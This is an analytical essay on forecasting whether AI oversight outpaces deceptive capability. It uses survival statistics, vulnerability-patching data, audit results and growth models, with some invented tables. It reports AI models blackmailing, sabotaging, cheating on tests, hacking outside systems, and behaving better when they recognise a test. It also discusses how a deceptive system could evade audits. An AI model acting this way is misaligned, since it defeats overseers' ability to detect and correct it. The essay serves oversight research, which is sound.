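Economists often use exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that a factor affects one quantity but not another. Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023) apply this idea to competing risks in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*. Their method requires one recorded characteristic that affects only the first timeline and another that affects only the second. It also assumes a copula from a known family with one unknown parameter, but the two timelines can have any shape. The characteristics must vary continuously, though Akhmedov adapts the method to characteristics with only a few levels, such as whether a company received a grant.

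For example, suppose that some races get a grant for oversight research, some get extra compute for general research, some get both and some get neither. The dependence follows the Clayton copula with a τ of 1/3, so the odds that at least one event has arrived are the sum of the odds for each. At some fixed date, the four groups look like this:

| Group | Odds for oversight | Odds for deceptive capability | Races still undecided |
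|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Grant | 2 | 1 | 25% |
| Extra compute | 1 | 3 | 20% |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 16.7% |

Observers see the last column but not the odds. Without extra compute, the grant reduces the undecided share by a quarter, from 33.3% to 25%. If the two times were independent, it would also reduce the share by a quarter among races with extra compute, from 20% to 15%. The actual figure is 16.7%, and observers can use the difference to work out how strong the dependence is.

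That difference is small, so measuring it takes a lot of data. An analyst using only these four percentages would need about 5,000 races in each group for the difference to be twice its standard error. Hiabu and colleagues tested their method on simulated samples of 100,000 and warn that smaller samples lead to very noisy or biased estimates.

Akhmedov also uses which event came first, which reduces the number of cases needed. In one set of simulations with 8,000 cases, where the characteristics had fairly weak effects, this raised the share of informative results from 36% to almost 100%. With 2,000 cases, the share was only 11% even with this information. Stronger effects don't always help, because one of the events may then almost never come first in some groups.

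It is hard to find a factor that affects only oversight. Even a safety grant may also advance capabilities, because a better understanding of what happens inside a model may help developers make it more capable, and researchers trained on the grant may move to capabilities work. Even a small side effect can badly distort the estimate. If the grant also raised the odds of deceptive capability by a fifth, the undecided shares would be 23.8% with the grant alone and 15.2% with both, and the analyst would estimate τ at 1/6, half its true value. It is just as hard to find a factor that affects only deceptive capability. A shortage of advanced chips would slow general AI research, but oversight researchers need chips too.

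Data from a single date wouldn't reveal the mistake about the grant, because some value of τ fits all four percentages. Akhmedov's test uses the winners and data from several dates, and rejects the model if no single value of τ fits them all. But a rejection doesn't show what went wrong. The grant may have affected both events, the analyst may have chosen the wrong family of copulas, or the dependence may have changed over time.

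### When overseers act on warning signs

Engineers have a method for races in which one side watches the other, such as when a maintenance crew tries to replace machine parts before they fail. Lindqvist points out that if maintenance and failure were independent, parts would go on failing at the same rate after the crew stopped doing maintenance.

Cooke's alternative is called random signs censoring. It assumes that a part gives some warning before it fails, and that the crew's chance of catching the warning doesn't depend on when the failure was due. In symbols, if X is the time of failure and Z is the time of replacement, the event Z < X is independent of X. As Lindqvist, Langseth and Støve (2003), in *Modeling of Dependence Between Critical Failure and Preventive Maintenance*, explain, it follows that

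P(X > x | X < Z) = P(X > x).

The failures the crew misses are therefore a fair sample of all those that would have happened without maintenance, so the analyst can estimate the failure timeline directly from them.

Data can contradict this assumption. If it holds, the prevented failures would have had the same timing as the observed ones. Each replacement comes before the failure it prevents, so replacements must tend to come earlier than observed failures. Cooke proved in 1993 that, at every age, the share of replacements still to come must then be smaller than the share of observed failures still to come. Any record that meets this condition fits some random-signs model, so meeting it doesn't prove the assumption. Lindqvist's later statement that assumptions of this kind are always untestable still seems too strong, because a record that doesn't meet the condition would count against the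 assumption.

Lindqvist and colleagues applied a more detailed version of the model to radios used by a commercial airline. The record had 218 confirmed failures and 107 unconfirmed ones, which they treated as early maintenance. If their fitted model is right, an analyst who assumed independence and constant hazards would overestimate the average time to failure by about 44%. But a test on the same data didn't reject that simpler model.

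In AI, deceptive capability would correspond to failure, and a timely countermeasure to maintenance. If the developers' chance of winning didn't depend on when the capability was due, the races they lost would be enough to estimate its timeline across all races. That estimate would be only slightly off in the ten imaginary races, where deceptive capability takes an average of 4.25 years in the four races the developers lose and 4.8 years over all ten.

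The developers' chance of winning probably does depend on when the capability is due. If it is due soon, they have little time to notice the signs, and if it is due late, it will arrive in a more advanced model, which may be better at hiding them, whereas a worn machine part can't hide its wear. Even if the condition held, it would identify only the timeline for deceptive capability, not the timeline for oversight.

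### Repairing software before attackers strike

Software security has unusually good public records of the race between fixing flaws and exploiting them. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also reports some flaws to open-source projects and lists them in a public ledger.

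Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has followed that ledger. The counts below come from his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The November figure for flaws reported but not marked as fixed comes from Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

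| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Only 15 more flaws were marked as fixed in about two months, while thousands were waiting. At that pace, the average reported flaw would wait nearly 40 years to be repaired. More likely, many repairs are recorded in the ledger late or never. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that compares VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's, accepts part of the criticism but argues that some of it misreads the data. It also notes that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own software.

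Many of the findings haven't reached a maintainer. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found over 29,000 possible flaws by October, but its staff had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. Some reports don't describe a real vulnerability, in which case there is no race. VulnCheck reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

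VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. The other 440 may not all be wins for defenders, because some flaws may still be unrepaired and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. The two known attacks may not be losses either, since attackers can exploit a flaw after its repair on machines whose owners haven't installed the update.

These totals also don't show how long each repair or attack took. To study the race properly, analysts would need at least three dates for each flaw: when someone discovered it, when a repair became available and when the first known attack happened.

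With those dates, software flaws would be a good test of the methods in this section. There are thousands of them, and analysts can often see when a flaw was attacked and when it was repaired, because maintainers still repair flaws after an attack. Analysts could hide the later date, estimate it by each method, and compare the estimates with the real date. The two times are unlikely to be independent. Maintainers may hurry to repair flaws they expect attackers to use, and attackers can study a published repair to learn where the flaw was. Better AI may also speed up both sides. Anthropic reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

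The backlog is a useful warning for AI oversight, where automated tests could also find misbehaviour faster than people can confirm and correct it. I wouldn't use the speed of software repair to predict the speed of oversight research, though. A software flaw stays the same while people look for it, and they can usually check whether a repair works. But a deceptive model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. If developers train it until a detector stops finding problems, it may only have learned to evade that detector.

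### A register of misbehaviours

AI companies could keep a record of their own smaller races. For each kind of misbehaviour, the record would list the date a company first saw it and the date a tested countermeasure existed. It would also include cases that don't yet have a tested countermeasure. The entries below are invented.

| Misbehaviour | Company | First seen | Tested countermeasure | Months exposed by December 2026 |
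|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tests | A | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 |
| Cheating on coding tests | B | March 2025 | October 2025 | 7 |
| Hiding mistakes | A | February 2025 | December 2025 | 10 |
| Hiding mistakes | B | June 2026 | None yet | 6 so far |
| Sabotaging a task | A | December 2025 | None yet | 12 so far |
| Underperforming on purpose | B | March 2025 | None yet | 21 so far |
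| Copying itself to another computer | A | Not seen | April 2026 | 0 |

The three cases that began with a sighting and now have a countermeasure took seven months on average, but that figure makes the companies look too quick because it leaves out the cases still open. The six misbehaviours that appeared add up to 60 months of exposure, during which the companies found three countermeasures. If the hazard is constant, it is about one in 20 per month, and the expected time from sighting to countermeasure is about 20 months. This estimate doesn't depend on how the two latent times are related, because observers can still follow work on a countermeasure after the misbehaviour appears.

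In the last row, Company A had a countermeasure before anyone saw the misbehaviour, so oversight won that race. A register compiled from incident reports would leave this race out, and oversight would appear to lose every time. To avoid this, companies would have to list in advance the misbehaviours they expect and record when they began testing for each.

A few more columns would make the register suitable for the methods above. Compute and oversight staff could serve as recorded characteristics, and model generation would link a company's successive races. Grants might provide an exclusion restriction, if someone could show that they affected only oversight. The register should also record whether a countermeasure still works on newer models, since a case may have to be reopened if it doesn't.

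A misbehaviour may exist long before anyone sees it, so companies should also record the last test that did not find it. The behaviour probably began between that test and the first sighting, if the test could have caught it.

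## Can anyone tell when either event has happened?

A register of misbehaviours needs dates, and so does the main race between adequate oversight and deceptive capability. People can infer those dates only from tests, and the tests for deceptive capability use the same oversight tools whose adequacy is in question.

### Known flaws and new situations

There is no agreed test for adequate oversight. The simplest approach is to try a tool on a problem whose answer is already known. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. AI agents that used it to investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave did better than agents using other methods. The tool also helped in a real audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, where it revealed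 cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

A test with a planted flaw can be scored clearly because the flaw is known, but its designers decide how hard the flaw is to find. Flaws that nobody planted may be harder to find, and it is difficult to say by how much.

A more demanding test is whether a fix still works in situations it wasn't designed for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations only reduced the rate to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning well about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more such examples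 reduced it to about 1%.

Training on cases like these dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so a company that used the dilemmas as its test of adequacy might have mistakenly declared success. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

Other training carried over much better. Training on examples of an AI giving thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour in the original dilemmas about as much, with roughly a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the test required the model to act rather than advise. It also produced the best overall score on the separate audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

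Similar evidence exists for fixes that AI agents devised. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they hadn't trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other results, because Kutasov and colleagues were searching for methods that generalise, and found some after trying several that didn't.

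Even the best of these results cover only the kinds of new situations that somebody thought to test. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, its failure rate in scenarios of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but this is little evidence of how it would behave in scenarios nobody thought to write. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out that their tests miss situations in which Claude would take harmful action.

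### Judging the risk that remains

Since no set of tests covers everything, companies end up judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this judgement on several claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. The report lists as limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Judging that oversight is good enough therefore depends partly on judging that deceptive capability hasn't arrived. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

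Such a judgement can be reversed. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two new models rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents had made the company less certain. If oversight had counted as adequate only when the risk was "very low", it would have passed that test and later failed it, even though no one had made the methods worse.

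Companies also have to put good methods to use. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, distinguish the capacity for oversight from the oversight a company actually achieves, which may be lower because checking takes time and money. They add that the amount of oversight needed can grow as AI does more of the research, since there is more work to review and each decision may matter more. A method could therefore pass a trial and be inadequate in daily use a year later.

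### Dates that lie between two tests

Evaluators find out whether a model can deceive them only when they test for it, so the arrival date is interval-censored, or known only to lie between two tests. The same is true of oversight if reviewers only check from time to time whether the methods pass. Suppose the tests in one year go like this:

| Start of | Test for deceptive capability | Test for adequate oversight |
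|---|---|---|
| March | Not found | No test |
| June | No test | Fails |
| September | Found | No test |
| December | No test | Passes |

The record doesn't show whether deceptive capability or adequate oversight came first. Evaluators found deceptive capability three months before oversight passed, but the capability could have arrived at any time from March to September, and oversight could have become adequate at any time from June to December. Because these intervals overlap, oversight might have been ready first, for example in July, with deceptive capability arriving in August.

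To get a probability, the forecaster must assume something about when events happen within each interval. Suppose every moment in an interval is equally likely and the two dates are independent. Oversight can have come first only if both dates fall between June and September, and the chance of that is one in four. Either order is equally likely within those three months, so the chance that oversight came first is one in eight. Without independence, the bounds for two separate timelines put that chance anywhere from zero to just under 50%. If the forecaster also drops the assumption that every moment is equally likely, any figure from 0% to 100% is consistent with the record.

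More frequent testing helps evaluators tell which event happened first. If they test for both events on the same days, and the tests are accurate, they can tell the order whenever a test day falls between the two events. If the events are two months apart, testing every six months will reveal the order about a third of the time, and testing monthly will always reveal it.

But the interval is only right if a negative result means the capability was absent. Suppose evaluators test every six months, and each test has an even chance of catching a capability that exists. On average, they will discover it nine months after it arrives, compared with three months if the tests were perfect. Even nine months is optimistic, because it assumes the tests are independent, when a test will probably miss a capability that a similar test has already missed.

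Discovery can be slow even when nothing is hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models that broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that were mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July 2026. In August, while collecting material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

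Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these incidents, yet one went unnoticed for about seven months. The company could still date it to January because it had kept the transcript, but a capability that no test has brought out leaves no such record.

### How weak tools make oversight look good

In a hypothetical set of 100 races, deceptive capability comes first in 60 and oversight in 40. The overseers' tools detect the deception in only half of those 60. In the other 30, as in race 8 of the imaginary ten, nobody notices the deception and observers record a win for oversight. The record then shows oversight winning 70 races, although it won only 40.

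In symbols, let p be oversight's true share of wins and d the share of deceptive capability's wins that the tools detect. If observers count every undetected case as a win for oversight, and there are no false alarms, oversight's recorded share is

1 − d(1 − p).

With p at 0.4 and d at 0.5, this gives 0.7. An observer who sees the 70 recorded wins can work backwards to the true number only by knowing d:

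| Share of deceptive capability's wins detected | Oversight's true wins, if the record shows 70 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 70 |
| 75% | 60 |
| 50% | 40 |
| 40% | 25 |
| 30% | 0 |

More races wouldn't help, because the same share of wins would go unrecorded. This problem adds to the one in Tsiatis's theorem, which assumes that observers record the winner correctly.

The trend in recorded wins can be as misleading as the total. Suppose better tools raise detection from 50% to 90% and oversight's true wins from 40 to 45. Its recorded wins drop from 70 to about 50, so the improvement looks like a sharp decline. If deceptive systems instead became better at hiding and detection fell to 20%, with true wins still at 40, recorded wins would rise to 88. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" may be a small example of the first effect, since the company became less confident after finding incidents that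 had already happened.

The size of d is hard to estimate for current models, but there are signs that some tests are getting less reliable. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in 43% of transcripts from audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal evidence that the model had recognised a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. As cheema criticises, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so outsiders can't use the 43% to correct the audit results.

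*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a test of behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A test that Fable 5.2 recognised could thus miss about four-fifths of its cheating on this task. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

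Lindsey also worries that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so overseers who read the written reasoning may catch less. That is a good argument for tools that look inside the model, but researchers also need to find out how much those tools miss.

The share of planted flaws that auditors find is one estimate of d. If they find 80%, the 70 recorded wins correspond to about 62 true ones. But if they catch real deception only half as often as planted flaws, the true number is 25. The correction therefore depends on how much harder real deception is to find, which auditors can't learn from planted flaws.

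Another option is to estimate the total number of cases from the overlap between two detection tools, much as ecologists estimate a population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose each tool finds 30 cases where deceptive capability came first, and 15 of these are the same. The second tool found half of what the first found, so if the tools work independently, it probably found about half of all cases, which puts the total at about 60. But a system that can hide from one tool may also be good at hiding from the other. If the tools had 24 cases in common, the same method would put the total at about 38, even if the true total were still 60. Tools that work in very different ways are therefore more useful than two versions of the same audit.

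### Testing old models again

Later audits can reveal some of what earlier ones missed. EleutherAI's mathematical model of oversight implies that a newer audit should find more misbehaviour in an unchanged AI system, and the group checked this against Anthropic's model cards. The cards report scores for "misaligned behaviour" on a scale from 1 to 10, measured with an auditing tool called Petri. Later cards include new scores for some of the same models, from newer versions of the audit. EleutherAI found that a given model's score tended to rise from one card to the next.

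The size of the effect is unclear. EleutherAI gives no average increase. It took the scores from bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, so some of the smaller rises may not be real. The scores also aren't rates, so a doubled score doesn't mean the model misbehaves twice as often.

A bigger problem is that the AI models that judge the transcripts changed along with the audits. A newer audit may have found behaviour that the old one missed, or a stricter judge may have scored the same behaviour worse. Anthropic could tell these explanations apart by having the new judge score the old transcripts. The result fits EleutherAI's prediction, but until someone does this, it is weak evidence for the rest of EleutherAI's model, since anyone who thinks audits are improving would have predicted the same.

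EleutherAI proposes doing such comparisons systematically. Companies would keep a representative set of old models, the software and tasks they worked with, and the old audits. They could then run every audit on every model. The invented figures below show the share of tasks in which each audit finds misbehaviour:

| | 2025 audit | 2026 audit | 2027 audit | 2028 audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 model | 2.0% | 3.2% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
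| 2026 model | 1.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 2027 model | 0.7% | 1.5% | 2.3% | 4.1% |

Misbehaviour would appear to have fallen by about two-thirds, from 2.0% to 0.7%, if every model were judged by the 2025 audit, but to have barely changed, from 2.0% to 2.3%, if each were judged by the audit from its own year. In the 2028 audit, the two later models misbehave slightly more than the 2025 model, and their figures are still rising, while the 2025 model's have levelled off at about 4%. If that is close to the true rate, the 2025 audit caught about half of that model's misbehaviour. This estimate of the detection rate doesn't depend on planted flaws.

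Testing stored models can also narrow the intervals between tests. In the example with overlapping intervals, evaluators could run the September test on the model they had tested in March. If that model also shows deceptive capability, the capability had arrived by March. Oversight failed its test in June, so the capability came first. If the company also kept models from the months in between, evaluators could test those too and perhaps date the capability's arrival to within a month.

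Checking after the fact takes work. Models often search the web during a task, and EleutherAI notes that the web is hard to preserve as it was. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies conduct retrospective studies of how well oversight worked, but rate these studies as the most laborious of their measures of oversight.

Flat results on old models, like the 3.9% and 4.0% in the first row, are reassuring because the newer audit found little more than the one before it, but they could also mean that the tools have stopped improving. EleutherAI therefore also checks whether the latest audits still find kinds of misbehaviour in new models that older audits missed. In the table, the 2028 audit passes this check because it finds much more in the 2027 model than the 2027 audit did.

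Even both signs together don't prove that the audits have found everything. All the audits may share a blind spot, such as a kind of situation nobody has thought to include. EleutherAI also concedes that a determined deceptive system might control which misbehaviour the overseers discover so that both signs stay healthy, though it thinks this balance would be delicate to maintain and might require a large advantage over the overseers. A flat result for an old model also may not hold for a newer one, which may be able to hide things the old one couldn't.

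The figures may also level off too slowly to be useful. In the table, companies don't learn how much the 2025 audit missed until 2028, after they have built several more generations of models. EleutherAI suggests that companies could handle this delay by using older, better-tested models, rather than the newest ones, to develop new models.

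## What do mathematical models of the race add?

Audits can only date past events, and there is no record of many earlier AI races to extrapolate from. Mathematical models instead use assumptions about how AI labour, research effort and safety knowledge affect one another. Several researchers built such models in 2026, but none of the models gives the order probability directly, because they track gradual quantities, such as the share of AI work that undermines oversight, rather than dated events.

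### Labour that builds its own successors

EleutherAI models the labour used to build the next generation of AI. Cooperative AI labour tends to make later systems easier to oversee and uncooperative labour tends to make them harder, and each tends to produce more of its own kind. Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, and h the amount of human labour per unit of AI labour.

Some human and cooperative AI work produces uncooperative systems by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Existing uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. Before developers fix anything, the new uncooperative labour is

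G = k(1 − u + h) + pu,

where k is the leakage rate and p is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. The central estimates are 0.062 for k and 1 for p. (The full model allows different leakage rates for humans and AI.)

Developers stop a fraction f of this labour. In the central estimate they throw away 70% of what they stop, for example by blocking an output, and turn the rest into cooperative labour. The total amount of new labour, N, and the change in u are then

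N = 1 − u + h + pu − 0.7fG

u′ = 1.75[(1 − f)G/N − u].

The prime means change per unit of growth in AI labour, where one unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7. In the equation for u′, the uncooperative share of existing labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour.

The fraction f depends on three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour: misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed (b), misbehaviour they have fixed (s), and ways for misbehaviour to escape developers (e).

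f = s/(b + s + e)

b′ = m(1 − u + h)/N − 1.27b − b

s′ = 1.27b − s

e′ = c + 2mu/N − e

Humans and cooperative AI document misbehaviour at a rate set by m, and developers fix documented cases at a rate of 1.27. New AI systems are harder to watch even if nothing in them is trying to hide, which adds c to the ways of escaping. Uncooperative labour adds more, with a coefficient of 2 because it is twice as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring. Both m and c are about 1. The last term in each equation represents the dilution of existing stocks as AI labour grows. Human labour stays constant, so it is diluted too, giving h′ = −h.

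At the central estimates, u eventually settles at about 25%, the level at which the uncooperative share of new labour matches the existing share. Once human labour is negligible, leakage supplies 0.062 × 0.75, or about 0.05, units of uncooperative labour, and self-reproduction supplies 0.25. Developers notice about 34% of misbehaviour at that point and have fixed 19%, so 0.24 units get through. Total new labour is 0.96 units, so 25% of it is uncooperative.

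The uncooperative share of AI labour starts at only 5%, and it rises even though nobody's methods get worse. EleutherAI estimates that human labour is now about five times AI labour, so uncooperative AI supplies about 0.8% of new labour by copying itself. That figure rises to about 5% once AI does nearly all the work.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk, and admits that this line is somewhat arbitrary. On the central path, the share crosses it about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour. Several single changes would keep it below the line:

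| Change, with everything else at its central value | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour reproduces itself 30% less well | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known misbehaviour six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known misbehaviour almost instantly | About 8% |
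| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

Fixing problems faster helps less and less because developers can fix only those they have noticed. Starting with a smaller share of uncooperative labour doesn't help in the long run, because the share reaches the same level anyway.

The last row of the table matters most. EleutherAI calibrates the model as if all the misbehaviour seen today tended to reproduce itself in later systems. It acknowledges that this isn't true yet, but it expects more misbehaviour to do so in future and uses the assumption as a crude way to represent that. Someone who doubts that expectation has little reason to worry about the 25%.

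### Good and bad paths that look alike

To explore the uncertainty, EleutherAI drew seven of the parameters at random hundreds of times. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in the long run in 35% of the draws. That figure fell to between 20% and 29% when leakage and self-reproduction could also fluctuate over time. These results depend on the ranges EleutherAI chose, so they aren't estimates of the real chance.

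In these worlds, an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% means a true rate of 2.8% if overseers notice 90% of cases, but 8.3% if they notice 30%. For every sampled path that ends well, EleutherAI found one that ends badly, and the observed rates of the two paths never differ by more than two percentage points.

Two percentage points is a wide margin when the observed rate today is about 2.5%, so a sufficiently precise audit could tell some of these pairs apart. But audits aren't that precise. In Google DeepMind's audits, which EleutherAI used as evidence, Gemini models sabotaged 2–3% of simulated tasks, and the rate fell to a fraction of a percent when the scenarios were more natural.

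Observed misbehaviour works better as a warning. Many bad paths look unlike any good path, and an observed rate of 20% means the true rate is above 10%. Weaker signals also help. If the observed rate is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of ending well rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. When AI labour is five times human labour, the same check gives 79% and 22%.

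A sudden failure would be easier to spot than a gradual one. Uncooperative systems need time to develop new ways of hiding, so after a sudden jump in leakage, observed misbehaviour rises temporarily until they develop them. If misbehaviour and evasion grow together slowly, this rise may not appear.

### When oversight has its own research equation

In EleutherAI's model, tripling the monitoring effort lowers the uncooperative share permanently. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a less encouraging result by giving capability and oversight separate research equations. Let A be AI capability and S the capability of oversight. AI systems do the research on both, and developers give a fixed share θ of that research labour to oversight:

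dA/dt = cA^(1−β) [(1 − θ)A]^λ

dS/dt = c′S^(1−β′) (θA)^λ′.

The exponent λ is the return to extra research labour, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ′ and β′ are the corresponding constants for oversight. Let ε = λ − β and ε′ = λ′ − β′. If ε is positive, capability grows faster and faster and would reach infinity at a finite date. Real capability can't become infinite, so the equations must stop being accurate before then.

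What happens to the ratio S/A? The capability equation simplifies to dA/dt = c(1 − θ)^λ A^(1+ε). The oversight equation becomes simpler if we follow S^β′ instead of S, because its rate of change is β′c′(θA)^λ′, which no longer contains S. Dividing this rate by dA/dt removes time:

d(S^β′)/dA = C A^(λ′−ε−1), where C = β′c′θ^λ′ / [c(1 − θ)^λ].

If λ′ is greater than ε, integrating gives an S^β′ that eventually grows like A^(λ′−ε). Taking the root and dividing by A gives

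S/A ≈ constant × A^((ε′−ε)/β′).

The safety share θ affects only the constant. If ε′ is smaller than ε, oversight falls ever further behind at any fixed share. If ε′ is larger, oversight eventually pulls ahead with any share above zero. If the two are equal, the power of A vanishes and the ratio settles at [c′θ^λ′ / (c(1 − θ)^λ)]^(1/β′), which rises with the safety share. If λ′ is below ε, a case the integration did not cover, oversight stops at a finite level while capability keeps growing.

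EleutherAI in effect assumes equality. In its equations, a unit of cooperative labour always documents the same amount of misbehaviour, however advanced AI becomes, and a unit of new AI labour always adds the same amount of opacity, so three times the monitoring works forever. EleutherAI lists the opacity assumption as a limitation, because opacity might grow faster or more slowly.

The long run may be too far away to matter, though. Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from an earlier working paper, which makes ε 0.39. If oversight research has slightly lower returns, with λ′ = 1.20 and β′ = 1.01, each thousandfold increase in capability cuts S/A to about a quarter. Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% makes S/A about nine times as high at a given level of capability, once the starting values no longer matter. Capability would have to grow about 80,000-fold before the decline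 cancelled that gain. Li and colleagues make the same point in general terms and warn against concluding that fixed safety spending is useless.

Preventing runaway growth also doesn't guarantee that oversight keeps up. In one of their examples, developers move labour from capability research to oversight as capability grows. Oversight gets 90% of the labour once capability has grown 100-fold, and 99% once it has grown 10,000-fold. Capability then grows at a steady exponential rate instead of exploding. But ideas in oversight get harder to find so quickly (λ′ = 1 and β′ = 2) that oversight (S) grows only like the square root of capability (A). If both start at 1, the ratio of oversight to capability falls to 0.13 when capability reaches 100, and to 0.014 when it reaches 10,000.

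### How much time remains once acceleration shows

Li and colleagues also ask how early an observer could tell that progress is accelerating. In their model, research produces ideas one at a time at random moments, and each idea raises capability by the same percentage. The observer sees every idea, knows the initial pace, and must decide once whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. In the table, capability starts by doubling about every 4.5 months, and "time left" is the time until capability would reach infinity.

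| Each idea raises capability by | Ideas needed | Mean months before the decision | Mean months left | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.07 | 9.36–10.82 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.56 | 4.40–6.88 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.67 | 0.85–2.80 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08–0.64 |

The observer gets plenty of data early on if progress comes from many small ideas, but learns about the acceleration only days or weeks before the end if progress comes in a few large jumps. The warning time therefore depends on the size of an idea, which Li and colleagues concede has no direct counterpart in real data.

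Waiting for proof could leave too little time to respond, even in the cases in the middle of the table. When each idea doubles capability, a response that takes 12 months to prepare has a 95% chance of being ready in time only if preparation begins while capability still takes at least 5.6 months to double. The model starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is already too short.

These figures are not a countdown for real AI. Li and colleagues prove that if there is any fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research, capability no longer becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth is still extremely fast with a three-month delay, since the logarithm of capability doubles about every six months. Real observers also see papers and model releases instead of ideas, although they may have other evidence, such as a company's internal data.

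### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A third approach assigns a probability of catastrophe to each path. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator who wants to make two promises. The first is that the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will stay below a ceiling. The second is that no capability milestone will arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't take the lead. The paper covers the period from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

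The hazard at any moment is

[w(F) + g(F)v] exp(−K),

where F is capability, v is how fast capability is rising, and K is the stock of safety knowledge. The term w(F) is the hazard from time spent. A dangerous model in use has more chances to do harm the longer it stays in use. The term g(F)v is the hazard from advancing, which comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody yet knows. It adds up per step of capability, so without new safety knowledge a slower climb has the same total hazard from advancing and more from time spent.

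Slowing down therefore helps mainly if safety research progresses during the extra time. Gan examines a rule that delays the final milestone by a year by reserving compute for customers and safety research. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same assumption, a one-year pause at the start would lower the probability by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the dangerous levels faster. The pause could instead raise the probability if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

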